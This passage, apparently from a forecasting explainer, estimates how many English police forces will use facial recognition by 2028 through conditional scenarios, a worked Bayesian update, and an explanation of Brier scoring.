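| By 31 December 2027, the Court of Appeal dismisses the challenge | Chance of a legal halt falls to 3% | 76% | 35 |
| By 31 December 2027, Parliament requires a judge's approval for each deployment | A quarter of the first scenario's probability moves to the second | 58% | 32 |
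| By 31 March 2028, records show that 25 or more forces used it in 2027 | See below | 93% | 37 |
| By 31 March 2028, records show that fewer than 25 did | See below | 37% | 25 |

A defeat for the Met would change the forecast more than a victory, since the forecast already factors in a likely police win. Even after a defeat, the probability would stay above half, because forces could rewrite their policies, as South Wales did, and resume using the technology before the end of 2028.

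The count for 2027 is the most informative event on the list. The first scenario predicts about 29 users that year and the second about 20. Suppose the chance of seeing 25 or more is 85 percent if the vans came in time, 10 percent if they were late and almost zero after a legal halt. If the records do show 25 or more, the new probability of the first scenario is:

> (0.76 × 0.85) / (0.76 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.10) = 0.646 / 0.665 = 0.971

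Putting 0.971 and 0.029 into the earlier line gives 93 percent.

Some prominent news should hardly change the forecast. The Met's new cameras in the West End will scan many more people, but the Met already counts as a user. A general election in 2028, which Shaw says most pundits expect, would probably come too late to make much difference, because a force that used the technology in January would count even if a new government banned it in the autumn.

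### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is:

> Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. (The original version of 1950 adds up the errors for both answers, which doubles the score.)

If at least 30 forces use the technology in 2028, the forecast of 74 percent scores (0.74 − 1)², or 0.07. If fewer do, it scores 0.74², or 0.55. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. A forecast based only on the recent adoption rate, without the vans, would be about 10 percent, as in the second scenario. It would score 0.81 if at least 30 forces use the technology and 0.01 if fewer do.

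One result cannot show who is the better forecaster. Events given a 74 percent probability should fail to happen about one time in four, and a forecaster who said 10 percent would then look much better. The average score over dozens of questions is more informative, provided the questions do not all depend on the same event. Ten questions about ten English police forces would add little to a single question, because the answers would mostly depend on the Home Office's vans.

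The forecaster should also decide in advance which versions of the forecast to score. If the records published by March 2028 raise the probability to 93 percent and the answer is yes, the updated forecast scores 0.005, far better than the original forecast's 0.07. Much of that improvement would come from already knowing how many forces had used the technology in 2027, so the forecaster needs to score the December 2026 forecast separately.
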